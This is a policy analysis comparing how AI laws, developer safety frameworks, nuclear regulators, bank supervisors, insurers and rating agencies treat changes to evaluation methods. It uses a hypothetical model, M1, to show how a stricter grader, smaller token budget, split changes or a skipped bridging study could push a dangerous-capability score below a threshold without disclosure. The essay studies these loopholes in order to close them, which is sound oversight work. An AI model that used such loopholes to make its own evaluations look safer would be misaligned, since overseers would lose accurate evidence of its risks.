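California's law separately requires the developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must do so before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and it can use a system card. The law doesn't explicitly require the summaries to include the token budget, the grader's instructions or the number of attempts. Developers therefore disclose more detail about their tests under the EU Code than in California's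 public summaries, but mainly to one office.

The California law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which can restrict what a developer says about its results after changing its methods. If the invented developer introduced a stricter grader and then announced that M1's successor had scored "no higher than M1 on the same test", it would probably break the ban. But the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a developer that believed the new grader was equivalent might well qualify. A false statement would be harder to identify if the developer published the successor's score without comparing it to anything.

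New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Broadband Breakfast describes it as similar to California's law, with safety disclosures and incident reports, plus a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of a developer's compliance with its safeguards, starting in 2028.

An annual audit could help outsiders learn about changes they would otherwise miss, because an auditor can look at internal records. How much it helps will depend on the wording of the framework the auditor checks against. If the framework commits the invented developer to 50 million tokens per task and staff allow only 5 million, the auditor can report a breach. If it commits the developer only to "appropriate elicitation", the auditor has to decide whether 5 million tokens was appropriate.

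### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes closer to covering the evaluation methods themselves. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. It defines a material modification as a significant change to a developer's framework, including "a significant change in the assessment, mitigation, or management of catastrophic risk" that the developer carries out under the framework.

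The addition matters because evaluation pipelines carry out assessment. A broad reading would cover a new grader or a much smaller token budget even if the framework's text stayed the same. A narrow reading would cover only changes to the framework that affect assessment, since the definition begins with a change "to such framework". The bill would leave this to the Commerce Department, where a new Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to issue criteria for deciding which changes are material. Those criteria could be based on the size of a change's effect, the kind of change, or whether it reverses a decision.

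A large developer that made a material modification would have to publish a justification within 30 days after making the change, but would not have to give anyone advance notice. Large developers are those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A developer that failed to publish could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation.

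The bill's one approval requirement applies to outside verifiers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation. To get the licence, the verifier would submit a plan naming the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate. The plan would also have to explain how the verifier will keep its methods up to date as the technology changes, which resembles a predetermined change plan.

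A verifier could lose its licence if it departed from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. This would create an odd imbalance, because the verifier would use methods the government had reviewed, while the developer could change its own tests and explain the changes afterwards.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would still let the verifier see what the developer had done, by giving it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier would have to report to the government at least every six months. If it concluded from new information that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days from reaching that conclusion to file an extra report. The Under Secretary could also order an additional assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, and a bridging study would fit that description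 well.

Under the July text, neither the verifier nor the Under Secretary could block a change of test. The bill gives the power to stop a developer to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on a model or its release after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary had published methods relevant to that finding, officials would have to apply them first, so the decision would rest partly on the government's test, not the developer's.

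All this may change before any of it becomes law. In September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version. The July text would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, but the revision would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. If the bill doesn't pass before a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

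A more drastic proposal from Representative Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to obtain federal charters and high-risk systems to be tested in isolated government facilities before release. Developers' changes to their own tests would then matter much less, because they would no longer control the decisive test.

### What developers' own frameworks require

Before these laws, only the companies' own policies governed changes to their frameworks, and those policies still determine who approves a change internally. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. Anthropic promised to publish each new version, with a log of the differences, before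 it took effect. This is a form of prior notice to the public, although the policy set no minimum period between the two.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviewed first and made a recommendation, the company's leadership decided, and a board committee oversaw the process. OpenAI committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year. Under its framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind aimed to share information with governments if a model reached a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards. A change to the test for that level would not have triggered this sharing.

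The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest these procedures come to an outside body, and Anthropic only had to consult it. The procedures also cover changes to the framework document itself, so they don't apply when a team rewrites a grader's instructions, unless the framework specifies those instructions.

The first version of Anthropic's policy described placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. The company later tested its models on different tasks without amending the policy. When it published a new version in October 2024, it acknowledged that the old wording could have required an amendment. It argued that the new tasks were a stronger measure of the same ability, and it rewrote the policy to remove the ambiguity. Anthropic may well have been right about the tasks, but it decided for itself that they were better and that the change needed no formal approval,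 and the public found out afterwards.

The same revision lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic argued that a tight schedule led to rushed, lower-quality elicitation. This is sensible, but the change also meant that a model could improve for longer before anyone tested it thoroughly.

Some revisions have changed what the companies promise to test for or protect against. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, and said it would handle it through its rules for model behaviour and its usage policies. It also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided it first confirmed that the risks had changed and said so publicly. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders,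 eight days before releasing the first model it applied that standard to.

Anthropic's move in February 2026 towards an overall assessment of risk could make changes in its methods harder to follow from outside. With a fixed threshold, anyone can see whether a new grader moves a model over it. A company that weighs a test alongside many other pieces of evidence can change the test, or give it less weight, without any visible reversal. A rule based on crossing thresholds would therefore cover fewer changes, though an overall judgement may still be the better way to assess a risk that no single test captures well.

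### How four changes to M1's test would fare

The table below shows the gap by applying the rules to particular changes. It assumes a hypothetical developer that is large enough for every rule to apply and has signed the EU Code. It also assumes that the FRONTIER Act has become law in its July form.

| Change | EU Code | California | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a 50% threshold stated in the framework to 60% | New framework to the AI Office within five business days of internal approval | New framework and justification published within 30 days, if material | Justification published within 30 days, if significant |
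| Raise the same threshold where only an internal test plan states it | Records; explanation in a later Model Report where relevant | No specific duty to report the change | Possibly a justification, depending on the criteria |
| Adopt a stricter grader that lowers M1's score | Records; description in the next Model Report | No specific duty to report the change | Possibly a justification, depending on the criteria |
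| Raise the token budget after release, which lifts M1 from 46% to 53% | Updated Model Report within a "reasonable" time | No specific duty to report the change | Possibly a justification; the verifier may also have to file an extra report |

None of the laws or policies in the table requires a developer to wait for consent, or even to give notice, before making the change. The requirements are weakest for changes to a threshold in an internal plan and for the stricter grader, although either could determine whether M1's successor gets extra safeguards.

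Comparing the first two rows also suggests an incentive problem. A developer that writes its thresholds, token budgets and grading rules into its framework has to publish or send an update whenever it materially changes them. In California it also has to comply with what it wrote. A developer that keeps its framework general avoids most of these duties. OpenAI's "indicative" thresholds for biology tests are an example, whatever the company's reasons for them. Rules that attach duties only to the framework therefore reward vague frameworks, which are also harder for an auditor to apply.

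OpenAI's quick replacement of a doubtful test for Astra suggests there is a case for leaving developers this much freedom. OpenAI and Anthropic have also described in their system cards several changes to graders and task sets that no law specifically required them to announce. Companies with the best practices may already disclose much of what a notice rule would require.

But voluntary disclosure depends on the developer recognising that a change matters and being willing to say so. Suppose M1's successor solves 104 tasks under the old grader and 97, just below the threshold, under a new one. If the developer has run both graders, the EU Code's requirement to report "all results" relevant to the model's risks should oblige it to report both numbers. If it adopted the new grader before testing the successor and never ran the old one, it can send the AI Office a complete and accurate report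 with only the new score of 48.5%. A developer that skips the bridging study therefore avoids having to disclose an awkward result.

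## How do nuclear regulators treat changes to safety analysis methods?

None of the AI laws or company policies described so far makes a developer wait for outside consent before changing a test. US nuclear regulation sometimes requires plant operators to get approval before changing a safety analysis method. Operators rely heavily on analysis to show that a plant is safe, because they can't break a reactor's main coolant pipe as a test. They calculate how hot the fuel would get, or how much pressure would build up in the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor), and compare the result with a limit. A less conservative calculation can make the same plant look safer, just as a stricter grader can make M1 look less capable.

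The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires each operator to keep a safety analysis report up to date. The report describes the plant, the accidents it must withstand, and the methods the operator used to show that it would withstand them. The NRC reviews the original report when it licenses the plant, so later changes can be compared with a written baseline.

### When an operator needs approval

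In the US, 10 CFR 50.59 determines which changes a nuclear plant operator can make without a licence amendment, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's form of approval (eCFR, *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, text in force in July 2026). An operator needs an amendment if a change affects the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria. The first six concern accidents and equipment failures; one, for example, is a more than minimal increase in the likely frequency of an accident. The seventh covers any change that would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material. The eighth covers a "departure from a method of evaluation" that the safety report describes and the operator used in its safety case.

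The operator decides whether a change meets any of these criteria. A staff paper (NRC, 1997) describes the rule as a threshold for review, not a test of safety. A change that needs approval may be safe, and the NRC may well approve it.

The NRC added the criterion on methods in 1999, when it relaxed several of the others. In the Federal Register (1999), it distinguished two safety margins. One comes from setting a limit well short of the point where a barrier would fail. The other comes from cautious assumptions in the method used to show that the plant meets the limit. Five commenters argued that the limits were cautious enough that the NRC didn't need to control changes to methods. The NRC disagreed, because the relaxed rule let operators make many changes to a plant as long as the calculated results stayed within the limits. An operator could therefore have made room for further changes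 by switching to a less cautious method. The NRC also considered requiring only that an analysis meet applicable standards, but decided this was too vague.

According to the Federal Register notice, an operator can try alternative methods or run extra studies without approval. The duty to seek approval begins when the operator relies on the revised method to show that the plant meets its requirements. A similar rule would let an AI developer try a new harness on M1 freely, as long as it didn't use the result to decide on safeguards.

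### What counts as a departure

An operator departs from its safety analysis method if it changes any element of the method, unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same". Switching to another method also counts as a departure, unless the NRC has approved that method "for the intended application".

A change to a method is "conservative" here if it moves the predicted result closer to the safety limit. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), a final draft from the industry's trade association, gives the example of a containment with a pressure limit of 50 pounds per square inch, where the existing method predicts a peak of 45 in the worst accident. If a revised method predicts 48, the change is conservative and the operator can adopt it without approval, because it leaves the operator less room to make other changes to the plant. If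 the revised method predicts 40, the operator needs approval, because the apparent margin would double from 5 to 10 without any improvement to the containment.

Results are "essentially the same" if they differ by no more than the margin of error for that type of analysis, even if the new result is slightly less cautious. The guidelines give the example of moving a calculation from a mainframe to a workstation, where the results differ by less than 1%. The NRC added that the difference must not affect whether the plant meets a limit. Before the NRC finalised the rule, an advisory committee warned that the criterion could become a "zero increase" constraint and suggested allowing any "minimal departure". The NRC instead chose wording intended to allow only a little flexibility.

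An operator can show that two methods agree by running both for the same plant conditions, which is effectively a bridging study. The industry guidelines recommend comparing how the results develop over time as well as their peaks. Two methods could predict the same maximum containment pressure but different times to reach it.

For example, an operator may want to raise the damping value its earthquake analysis assumes for the plant's pipes from the 0.5% in its safety report to 2%. The damping value describes how quickly the pipes' shaking dies away. With the higher value, the pipes would shake less in the calculation and the stresses would come out lower. These results are neither more conservative than the old ones nor essentially the same, so the operator must get approval first.

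The same operator could use 2% without new approval if the NRC had already approved a different earthquake method that combined this value with certain other assumptions, and the operator adopted all of them. The Nuclear Energy Institute treats a mixture of old and new methods as a change to the existing one, so the operator has to compare the results. Without this rule, an operator could combine the most favourable assumptions from several approved methods in a way the NRC had never reviewed.

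The NRC also distinguishes a method from its inputs. If an operator replaces an instrument, the new instrument's measurement error is an input, and the operator assesses the replacement as a change to the plant. But an operator that stops allowing for measurement error in the calculation has changed the method. In AI testing, the model would be the input, and nearly everything else in the evaluation pipeline would be part of the method.

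The rules for changing a limit are stricter still. In another of the industry's examples, an operator finds corrosion in a containment and proposes to lower its design pressure from 55 to 48 pounds per square inch. The operator needs approval even though the new limit is more cautious, because altering a limit in either direction is a fundamental change to the design.

### From screening to report

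The operator first checks whether a more specific regulation covers the change. It then screens the change to see whether it affects anything the rule protects. If it does, the operator evaluates it against the eight criteria, or against only the eighth if the change is solely to a method. If the change needs approval, the operator applies for an amendment and waits for it. Otherwise, it records why approval isn't needed and goes ahead. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of each change made without approval, with a summary of the evaluation.

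The NRC later learns from the operator's report about changes that the operator evaluated and decided it could make without NRC approval. But the operator doesn't have to write an evaluation for changes it screened out at the start. If it wrongly decides that a change falls outside the rule, the NRC won't learn about that change from the report.

Even experts can disagree about which baseline a revised method should be compared with. The industry guidelines that the NRC endorsed in November 2000 contained an ambiguous sentence, which allowed a revised method without approval if its results were at least as conservative as those of the previous revision, or of "another methodology previously accepted by NRC". Suppose an operator's current method predicts a pressure of 45, a method the NRC accepted for a different plant predicts 38, and the operator's revised method predicts 40. The operator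 could read the sentence as allowing a comparison with 38, which would make the revision conservative. But the regulation requires a comparison with 45, so the revision is less conservative and needs approval.

The NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2019) corrected this after a review of damaged steam generators at the San Onofre plant in California ("What goes wrong when firms classify their own changes?"). An operator that changes part of its method must show that the results are conservative or essentially the same. An operator that switches to an approved method must instead show that the approval covers its use, and needn't compare the results. An earlier draft, *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016), stated more explicitly that any comparison must be with the method currently in the safety report.

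That baseline can still move, because the rule treats the safety report as including changes the operator has made without approval since the report was last updated. An operator could therefore make several small changes to a method, each version essentially the same as the one before, and end up with a method that is no longer essentially the same as the one the NRC reviewed. The criterion on methods does not explicitly limit the total change. The NRC originally proposed extra reporting to help it track the combined effect of small changes to a plant, but left this out of the final 1999 rule after many commenters called it burdensome.

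### Core cooling and the sum of absolute changes

The NRC does limit the total for one important type of calculation. If a reactor loses its coolant, emergency systems have to keep the fuel from overheating. The operator uses a computer model to calculate the highest temperature the metal cladding around the fuel would reach, which must not exceed 2,200 °F. The industry guidelines direct operators to handle changes that affect this temperature under 10 CFR 50.46 instead of 50.59.

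eCFR's *§ 50.46 Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems*, as in force in July 2026, defines an "evaluation model" to include the computer programs, their assumptions, the treatment of inputs and outputs, and everything else needed to specify the calculation. This is close to an evaluation pipeline in AI testing, although the limit that the results must meet is separate from the evaluation model.

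The operator has to estimate the effect of every change to the model and every error found in it. A change or error is significant if it moves the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F from the result of the last acceptable model. Several changes and errors are also significant together if the absolute values of their effects add up to more than 50 °F. An increase of 30 °F and a decrease of 30 °F, for example, add up to 60 °F.

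For example, an operator's last acceptable model gives a peak temperature of 1,900 °F. The operator then corrects a programming error and later improves the formula for heat transfer:

| Step | Effect (°F) | Calculated peak (°F) | Net change (°F) | Sum of absolute changes (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last acceptable model | – | 1,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct a programming error | +30 | 1,930 | +30 | 30 |
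| Improve the heat-transfer formula | −35 | 1,895 | −5 | 65 |

The final temperature is only 5 °F below the original, and neither step exceeds 50 °F. But the absolute changes add up to 30 + 35 = 65 °F, so the second step makes the total significant. Adding absolute changes makes sense because the effects might not cancel under other conditions. It also stops an operator from hiding an unwelcome correction by pairing it with a favourable one.

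At least once a year, the operator must report every change or error that affects the calculated temperature. It must report a significant change or error within 30 days and include a proposed schedule for a new analysis or other action to show that the plant still complies. Unless the plant has an approved scheduling system, NRC staff set the schedule within 60 days of receiving the proposal. If the corrected calculation exceeds a limit, the operator must also propose immediate steps to fix the problem.

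The core-cooling rule requires later notice of changes, not approval. It covers changes in both directions and counts them toward a running total, whereas the 50.59 criterion on methods requires approval, but not for changes in the cautious direction. The core-cooling rule also treats a correction the same way as a deliberate change, which seems right because both show that earlier results depended on something the operator has now revised.

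### The 2026 proposal

The NRC may soon loosen its control over methods. In July 2026, following an executive order to overhaul its regulations, it published a proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Under the proposal, an operator could change a method without approval if the NRC had approved its programme for checking that kind of method, even if the results were less cautious. The programme would have to verify that the software solves its equations correctly, validate the results against evidence, and quantify the remaining uncertainty. The new method would have to meet the programme's criteria, with more rigorous checks for riskier uses.

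The argument for the change is that operators now have far more computing power and data than in 1999. A more realistic method often removes some of the old one's caution, so it counts as a departure even if it is better. The NRC argues that requiring an amendment discourages operators from adopting better tools. The Nuclear Energy Institute made a similar complaint about the pre-1999 rule, under which some operators withdrew beneficial changes to avoid the amendment process. The institute represents the industry, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but the same problem could easily arise with AI tests that need frequent improvement.

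In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, broadly supported the proposal. The committee described it as a shift from approving each model to approving the process for checking models of low or medium risk. But it thought that developers of new reactor designs might struggle to use the programme because they lack operating experience. The NRC, however, expects new designs to benefit particularly, because their developers could update methods as data came in. AI developers are in a similar position to these reactor developers, because their methods change quickly and they have little evidence from real incidents to check them against.

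The NRC took comments until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the agency's chairman wanted the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In October the NRC finalised a separate rule on using data from government demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* called this the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order, so the proposal on methods was still pending then.

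### How well this fits AI testing

The nuclear rules depend on a written reference method, an agreed safe direction and a physical quantity with a known limit. AI testing has some written reference methods and much agreement on the safe direction, but very little that resembles a physical quantity with a known limit.

A developer that has signed the EU Code already describes its tests in a Model Report, which could serve as the written baseline. Under the nuclear rule, the eighth criterion doesn't cover a method that the safety report doesn't describe, so operators have some incentive to keep their reports vague. The NRC can counter this when it reviews the original report, but AI developers have no licence, and no outside body has to review and accept a developer's description of its tests before the developer uses it. Someone would have to decide how much detail the baseline needs, including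 whether it must state the grader's instructions and the token budget.

The safe direction is clearer, because in a test of dangerous capabilities a higher score brings the model closer to the threshold. A change that raises scores is therefore conservative. The invented developer could freely adopt a new harness that raised M1's score from 46% to 49%, but would need approval for a new grader that lowered it to 42%. This would focus scrutiny on changes that make a model look safer, where the EU Code is weakest. It would also counter the bias that arises when staff look for errors only after a worrying score.

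However, a change of method can be conservative for one model but not for another. When METR revised its task set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose and its estimate for an older version of GPT-4 fell. A developer that tried new tasks only on M1 might wrongly conclude that they were also stricter for M1's successor. The nuclear rule could also discourage voluntary improvements. A developer that adopted a harsher test without approval might need approval to go back to the old one, so it might decide not to try the harsher test. And if a developer makes an overall judgement instead of using a threshold, it may not be obvious whether a change to one test is conservative.

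AI testing has no equivalent of cladding temperature. The NRC requires operators to compare their core-cooling models with relevant experiments and estimate the uncertainty, or to follow a set of prescribed modelling features. The share of cyberattack tasks that M1 solves depends on which tasks the developer chose, and nobody knows whether danger begins at 50%. OpenAI also relied on judgement to set its provisional biology thresholds. Ten percentage points on one test may mean something quite different from ten on another, so a regulator couldn't simply replace 50 °F with the same number of points for every AI test.

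Random variation makes the comparison even harder, because a developer with a noisy test would have a wider margin of error and could call larger changes "essentially the same". It would help to apply the NRC's condition that the difference must not affect whether a limit is met, but M1 is only 4 points from its threshold.

Adding up absolute changes has the opposite problem, because random noise accumulates instead of canceling out. In the earlier paired comparison, where 26 of M1's 200 results flipped by chance, the standard error was about 2.5 points. A change with no real effect would then appear to move the score by about 2 points on average, up or down. Three such changes would add up to about 6 points on average and could trigger a five-point limit. The developer would have to repeat each comparison several times to reduce the noise before adding the result to the total.

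## How do financial regulators treat changes to risk models and rating methods?

Bank supervisors can measure the effect of a model change in money, much as nuclear regulators can measure a change to a core-cooling model in degrees. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, mostly its shareholders' money, which absorbs the losses when borrowers don't repay. Riskier loans require more capital, and a large bank can get permission to use its own models to estimate how risky its loans are. Capital is expensive, so the bank benefits from a model that makes its loans look safe, as an AI developer benefits from a test that makes M1 look harmless. JPMorgan's 2012 change to a trading-risk model is the best-known example of the danger (see "What goes wrong when firms classify their own changes?").

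The bank's model estimates how likely borrowers are to default and how much the bank would lose if they did. A formula turns these estimates into a risk weight for each loan. A €100,000 mortgage with a risk weight of 20% counts as €20,000 of risk-weighted assets, and the bank must have capital of at least 8% of that amount, or €1,600, before any extra buffers. If a revised model lowers the risk weight to 15%, the minimum falls to €1,200, although the borrower is no more likely to repay than before.

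### Approval, prior notice and later notice

EU law requires a bank to get its supervisor's permission for material changes to these models and to notify the supervisor of all other changes. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sets out which changes are material. It also sets out which of the other changes a bank must report at least two months before making them and which it can report afterwards, at least once a year.

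A bank needs approval if a change reduces its risk-weighted assets for credit risk by at least 1.5% across the whole banking group, or by at least 15% for the loans that the model covers. It must give prior notice if the reduction for those loans is at least 5%. The regulation also lists kinds of change that need approval or prior notice regardless of size.

The table below applies the percentages to a hypothetical bank with €200 billion of risk-weighted assets. Its mortgage model accounts for €10 billion of these and its corporate model for €60 billion. None of the changes is on the regulation's lists.

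| Model | Risk-weighted assets before and after (€ billion) | Fall for loans covered | Fall for whole bank | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | 10 → 9.7 | 3% | 0.15% | Later notice |
| Mortgage | 10 → 9.3 | 7% | 0.35% | Prior notice |
| Mortgage | 10 → 8.4 | 16% | 0.8% | Approval |
| Corporate | 60 → 56.4 | 6% | 1.8% | Approval |
| Mortgage | 10 → 11.6 | None (16% rise) | None | Later notice |

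The third change would reduce the bank's minimum capital by 8% of €1.6 billion, or €128 million. It needs approval because of its large effect on a small set of loans. The change to the corporate model needs approval because even a modest percentage change to a large portfolio involves a large sum. The last change makes the mortgages look riskier, so later notice is enough.

To measure a reduction, the bank does a bridging study, running the old and new models on the same loans at the same date. If an exact calculation isn't feasible, it can use a representative sample.

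The same regulation sets different rules for market risk models, which estimate possible losses on traded investments. The bank counts both increases and decreases, repeats the comparison for up to 15 business days, and uses the largest effect. That seems sensible for a portfolio that changes daily, but taking the largest of many noisy AI test results would cause false alarms, so an average would be better.

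The bank classifies its own changes, but must choose the stricter category when in doubt. Even for a change that needs only notice, the bank must send the supervisor a description, the reasons for the change and, where applicable, its effect on capital. During the two months of prior notice, the supervisor can object that the change is material, and the bank then needs approval.

### Changes that matter whatever their size

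The regulation's long list of changes that need approval includes a new definition of default, a new modelling approach for grading borrowers and a new basic method for estimating losses. In March 2026, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, sent the Commission a proposal that would shorten the list considerably. The proposal, *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), keeps the 1.5%, 15% and 5% thresholds but relies on them more heavily, partly because approvals were taking up too much of supervisors' time ("Who should receive the notices, and what would the system cost?"). The draft cannot take effect until the Commission endorses it.

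Under the draft, a bank would still need approval for a fundamental redesign, even if its capital requirement stayed the same. Replacing a simple linear model with a neural network is one example, because the result is harder to interpret and challenge. Another is switching from the bank's own default records to outside data to decide which factors predict default.

The EBA considered relying on the percentages alone, but estimated that about 70% of the changes classed as material in the past three years would then no longer have counted as material. It rejected the idea as going too far. A change in how a model ranks borrowers may have little effect on capital today but a large one in a recession, so a calculation based on current loans could miss it. AI tests have the same weakness. A new grader might leave M1's score unchanged because M1 rarely gets far enough on the hardest tasks for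 the difference to matter, but it might lower the score of a more capable successor.

It also rejected a rule that would have required approval only if a change both appeared on the list and exceeded a percentage. Under that rule, a bank could have cut its capital requirement substantially without approval, through a type of change that nobody had thought to list. Lowering the percentages would have been no better, because it would have required approval mostly for changes that supervisors had no reason to examine.

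For a change to the definition of default, the draft counts how many borrowers or loans move into or out of default and divides that count by the number of defaults before the change. Suppose the bank had 1,000 defaults and a new definition adds 60 and removes 55. The net change is 0.5%, but the measure is 11.5%. The same measure would have detected the change of judges in the medical scribe audit, where the reversed verdicts nearly cancelled out. However, the EBA leaves each bank to decide what percentage is significant.

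A bank's validation process, the checks it runs on its own models, is the closest match to an AI evaluation pipeline. At present a bank needs approval for changes to validation that alter its judgement of a model's accuracy. Under the draft, it would instead give prior notice if the change clearly makes validation more lenient, such as removing a test without replacing it or lowering a pass mark. For a stricter test, notice after the change would be enough. Under such a rule, the invented developer's plan to raise its danger threshold from 50% to 60% would count as more lenient, and this would be clear without running M1 again.

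But the rule covers only changes that "unequivocally" make validation more lenient. A revision that is harsher on some models and easier on others would normally require only notice afterwards. METR's revised task set had such mixed effects, and many changes to AI tests probably would too. The instruction to choose the stricter category when in doubt helps a little, but a bank could argue that it doesn't apply when the effects are clearly mixed.

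Banks also asked for lighter treatment of routine updates, arguing that the rules might discourage machine learning. The EBA replied that the law requires notice of every change, and that credit models shouldn't need frequent updates because credit risk is fairly stable. AI developers can't rely on such stability ("How can a boundary hold when the model changes with every training run?"). The EBA also didn't exempt corrections that a supervisor has demanded, so a bank may still need approval to make them.

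### Why a bank can't split a change

Suppose a bank wants to reduce the risk-weighted assets of its mortgages from €10 billion to €8.4 billion. Making this 16% reduction in one step would require approval. The bank could instead make four reductions of €0.4 billion each. These would be 4%, 4.2%, 4.3% and 4.5% of the preceding amount, so the bank would only have to notify the regulator after each one.

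The European Commission's regulation forbids a bank to split one material change into several smaller ones, but doesn't explain how to recognise a split. A split is easy to recognise if the bank has a single plan for all the steps, but harder if it claims to have thought of each one separately. The EBA's more specific draft would require the bank to treat modifications as one change if they are of the same kind or if it makes them to the same model at the same time. For example, a bank that applies a new way of valuing collateral first to houses and later to offices would have to add up the effects. It could assess the stages separately only if this made the work more efficient, the rollout took more than a year and it had notified the supervisor of its plan.

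Two gaps remain. It's unclear whether different kinds of modification made one after another count towards a shared total, as they do under the nuclear rule on core cooling. Also, when a change affects several models, the draft has the bank assess it separately for each one. If a change reduced risk-weighted assets by €2 billion under each of three large models, the hypothetical bank's total would fall by 3%, but each model would account for only 1%, so the change could avoid the 1.5% threshold. The EBA chose separate assessment to reduce complexity and the burden on banks.

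An AI developer could split a change similarly. It might adopt a slightly stricter grader in March, a smaller token budget in May and a new rule for counting refusals in July, with each change lowering M1's score by 2 points. A rule against splitting would be much easier to enforce if it required comparing the July method with the last reviewed version, regardless of the developer's reasons for each step.

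### Using a new model before anyone has reviewed it

Some banks told the EBA that they had waited several years for a decision on approval, and a bank may have to keep its old and new models running in the meantime. In March the European Central Bank (ECB, 2026), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, announced a change to reduce the delay. From 1 October it would let banks use most materially changed credit models soon after they had submitted a complete application. The bank's internal control function must first credibly confirm that the new model complies with the rules.

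Until the ECB has investigated the model on site, the bank has to keep its risk weights at 98% or more of their current level. With this limit, risk-weighted assets for the mortgage model in the third row of the table would fall from €10 billion to €9.8 billion instead of €8.4 billion, and the bank's minimum capital would fall by €16 million instead of €128 million. In sensitive cases, the ECB can still make the bank wait for an investigation before using the model.

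This idea would transfer well to AI. Suppose M1's successor solves 104 tasks under the old grader and 97 under a new one. The developer could start using the new grader at once, but keep the safeguards required for a score of 104 until an outside reviewer has checked it. Researchers would get better tests without delay, and the developer would gain little by choosing a lenient one. If the new grader is right, the developer would have to keep unnecessary safeguards for a while, which gives it a reason to provide good evidence quickly. The developer would need a bridging study to get the score under the old grader.

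### Insurers classify changes under an approved policy

Large insurers can also use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Under Article 115 of Solvency II, the EU's main insurance law, an insurer proposes its own policy for changing its model, and the supervisor approves that policy along with the original model. The law doesn't set one percentage for all insurers. *Policy for changing the full and partial internal models*, by EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, reproduces the article.

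The policy must specify which changes are minor and which are major. The insurer can make minor changes without prior approval if it follows the policy, but it needs approval for major changes and for any change to the policy itself. Without the last requirement, an insurer could rewrite the policy to classify a major change as minor, then make that change without approval.

An insurer's policy might, for example, define a major change as one that lowers its capital requirement by 5% or replaces its method for modelling floods. A company that sells mostly life insurance would need different criteria. The PRA, the UK's insurance supervisor, expects insurers to apply for approval when minor changes add up to a major one.

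An AI company's safety framework can also describe how the company will revise it, but no outside body has to approve that procedure before the company uses it.

### Rating agencies must say which ratings will change

Credit rating agencies judge how likely companies and governments are to repay their debts. Most earn their fees from the borrowers they rate, so a more generous method could win them business. EU and US rules nevertheless rely on disclosure instead of approval. The law bars regulators from dictating the agencies' methods, partly to keep governments from influencing ratings of their own debt.

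Under EU Regulation 1060/2009, as amended in 2013, a credit rating agency that plans a material change to a rating method must publish the proposal, explain its reasons and likely consequences, and invite comments for a month. It must notify its supervisor, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), at the same time. After changing the method, the agency must immediately disclose which ratings are likely to be affected, and publish the results of the consultation. It must then review those ratings within six months, keeping them under observation in the meantime, and revise any that the new method changes.

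In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17g-8 requires a credit rating agency to have procedures to ensure that its board approves its methods and that it promptly publishes material changes, the reasons for them and the likelihood that current ratings will change. The agency must apply a changed method consistently to the ratings it covers. It must also publish notice of significant errors that might alter a rating, and disclose which version of a method it used for each rating. The US rules don't require a public consultation.

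Duties of this kind would fill a gap in AI rules. If a larger token budget lifts M1 over its threshold, it might do the same to some of the invented developer's older models. A rating agency in this position would have to identify the affected ratings and review them. Under a similar duty, the developer would have to list the models still in use whose results might change, and retest them by a deadline. Outside readers could also use the list to see whether a change had any practical consequences. The developer couldn't publish every detail of a test for biological weapons, but it could name the affected models without revealing the questions.

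### The United States leaves generative AI out

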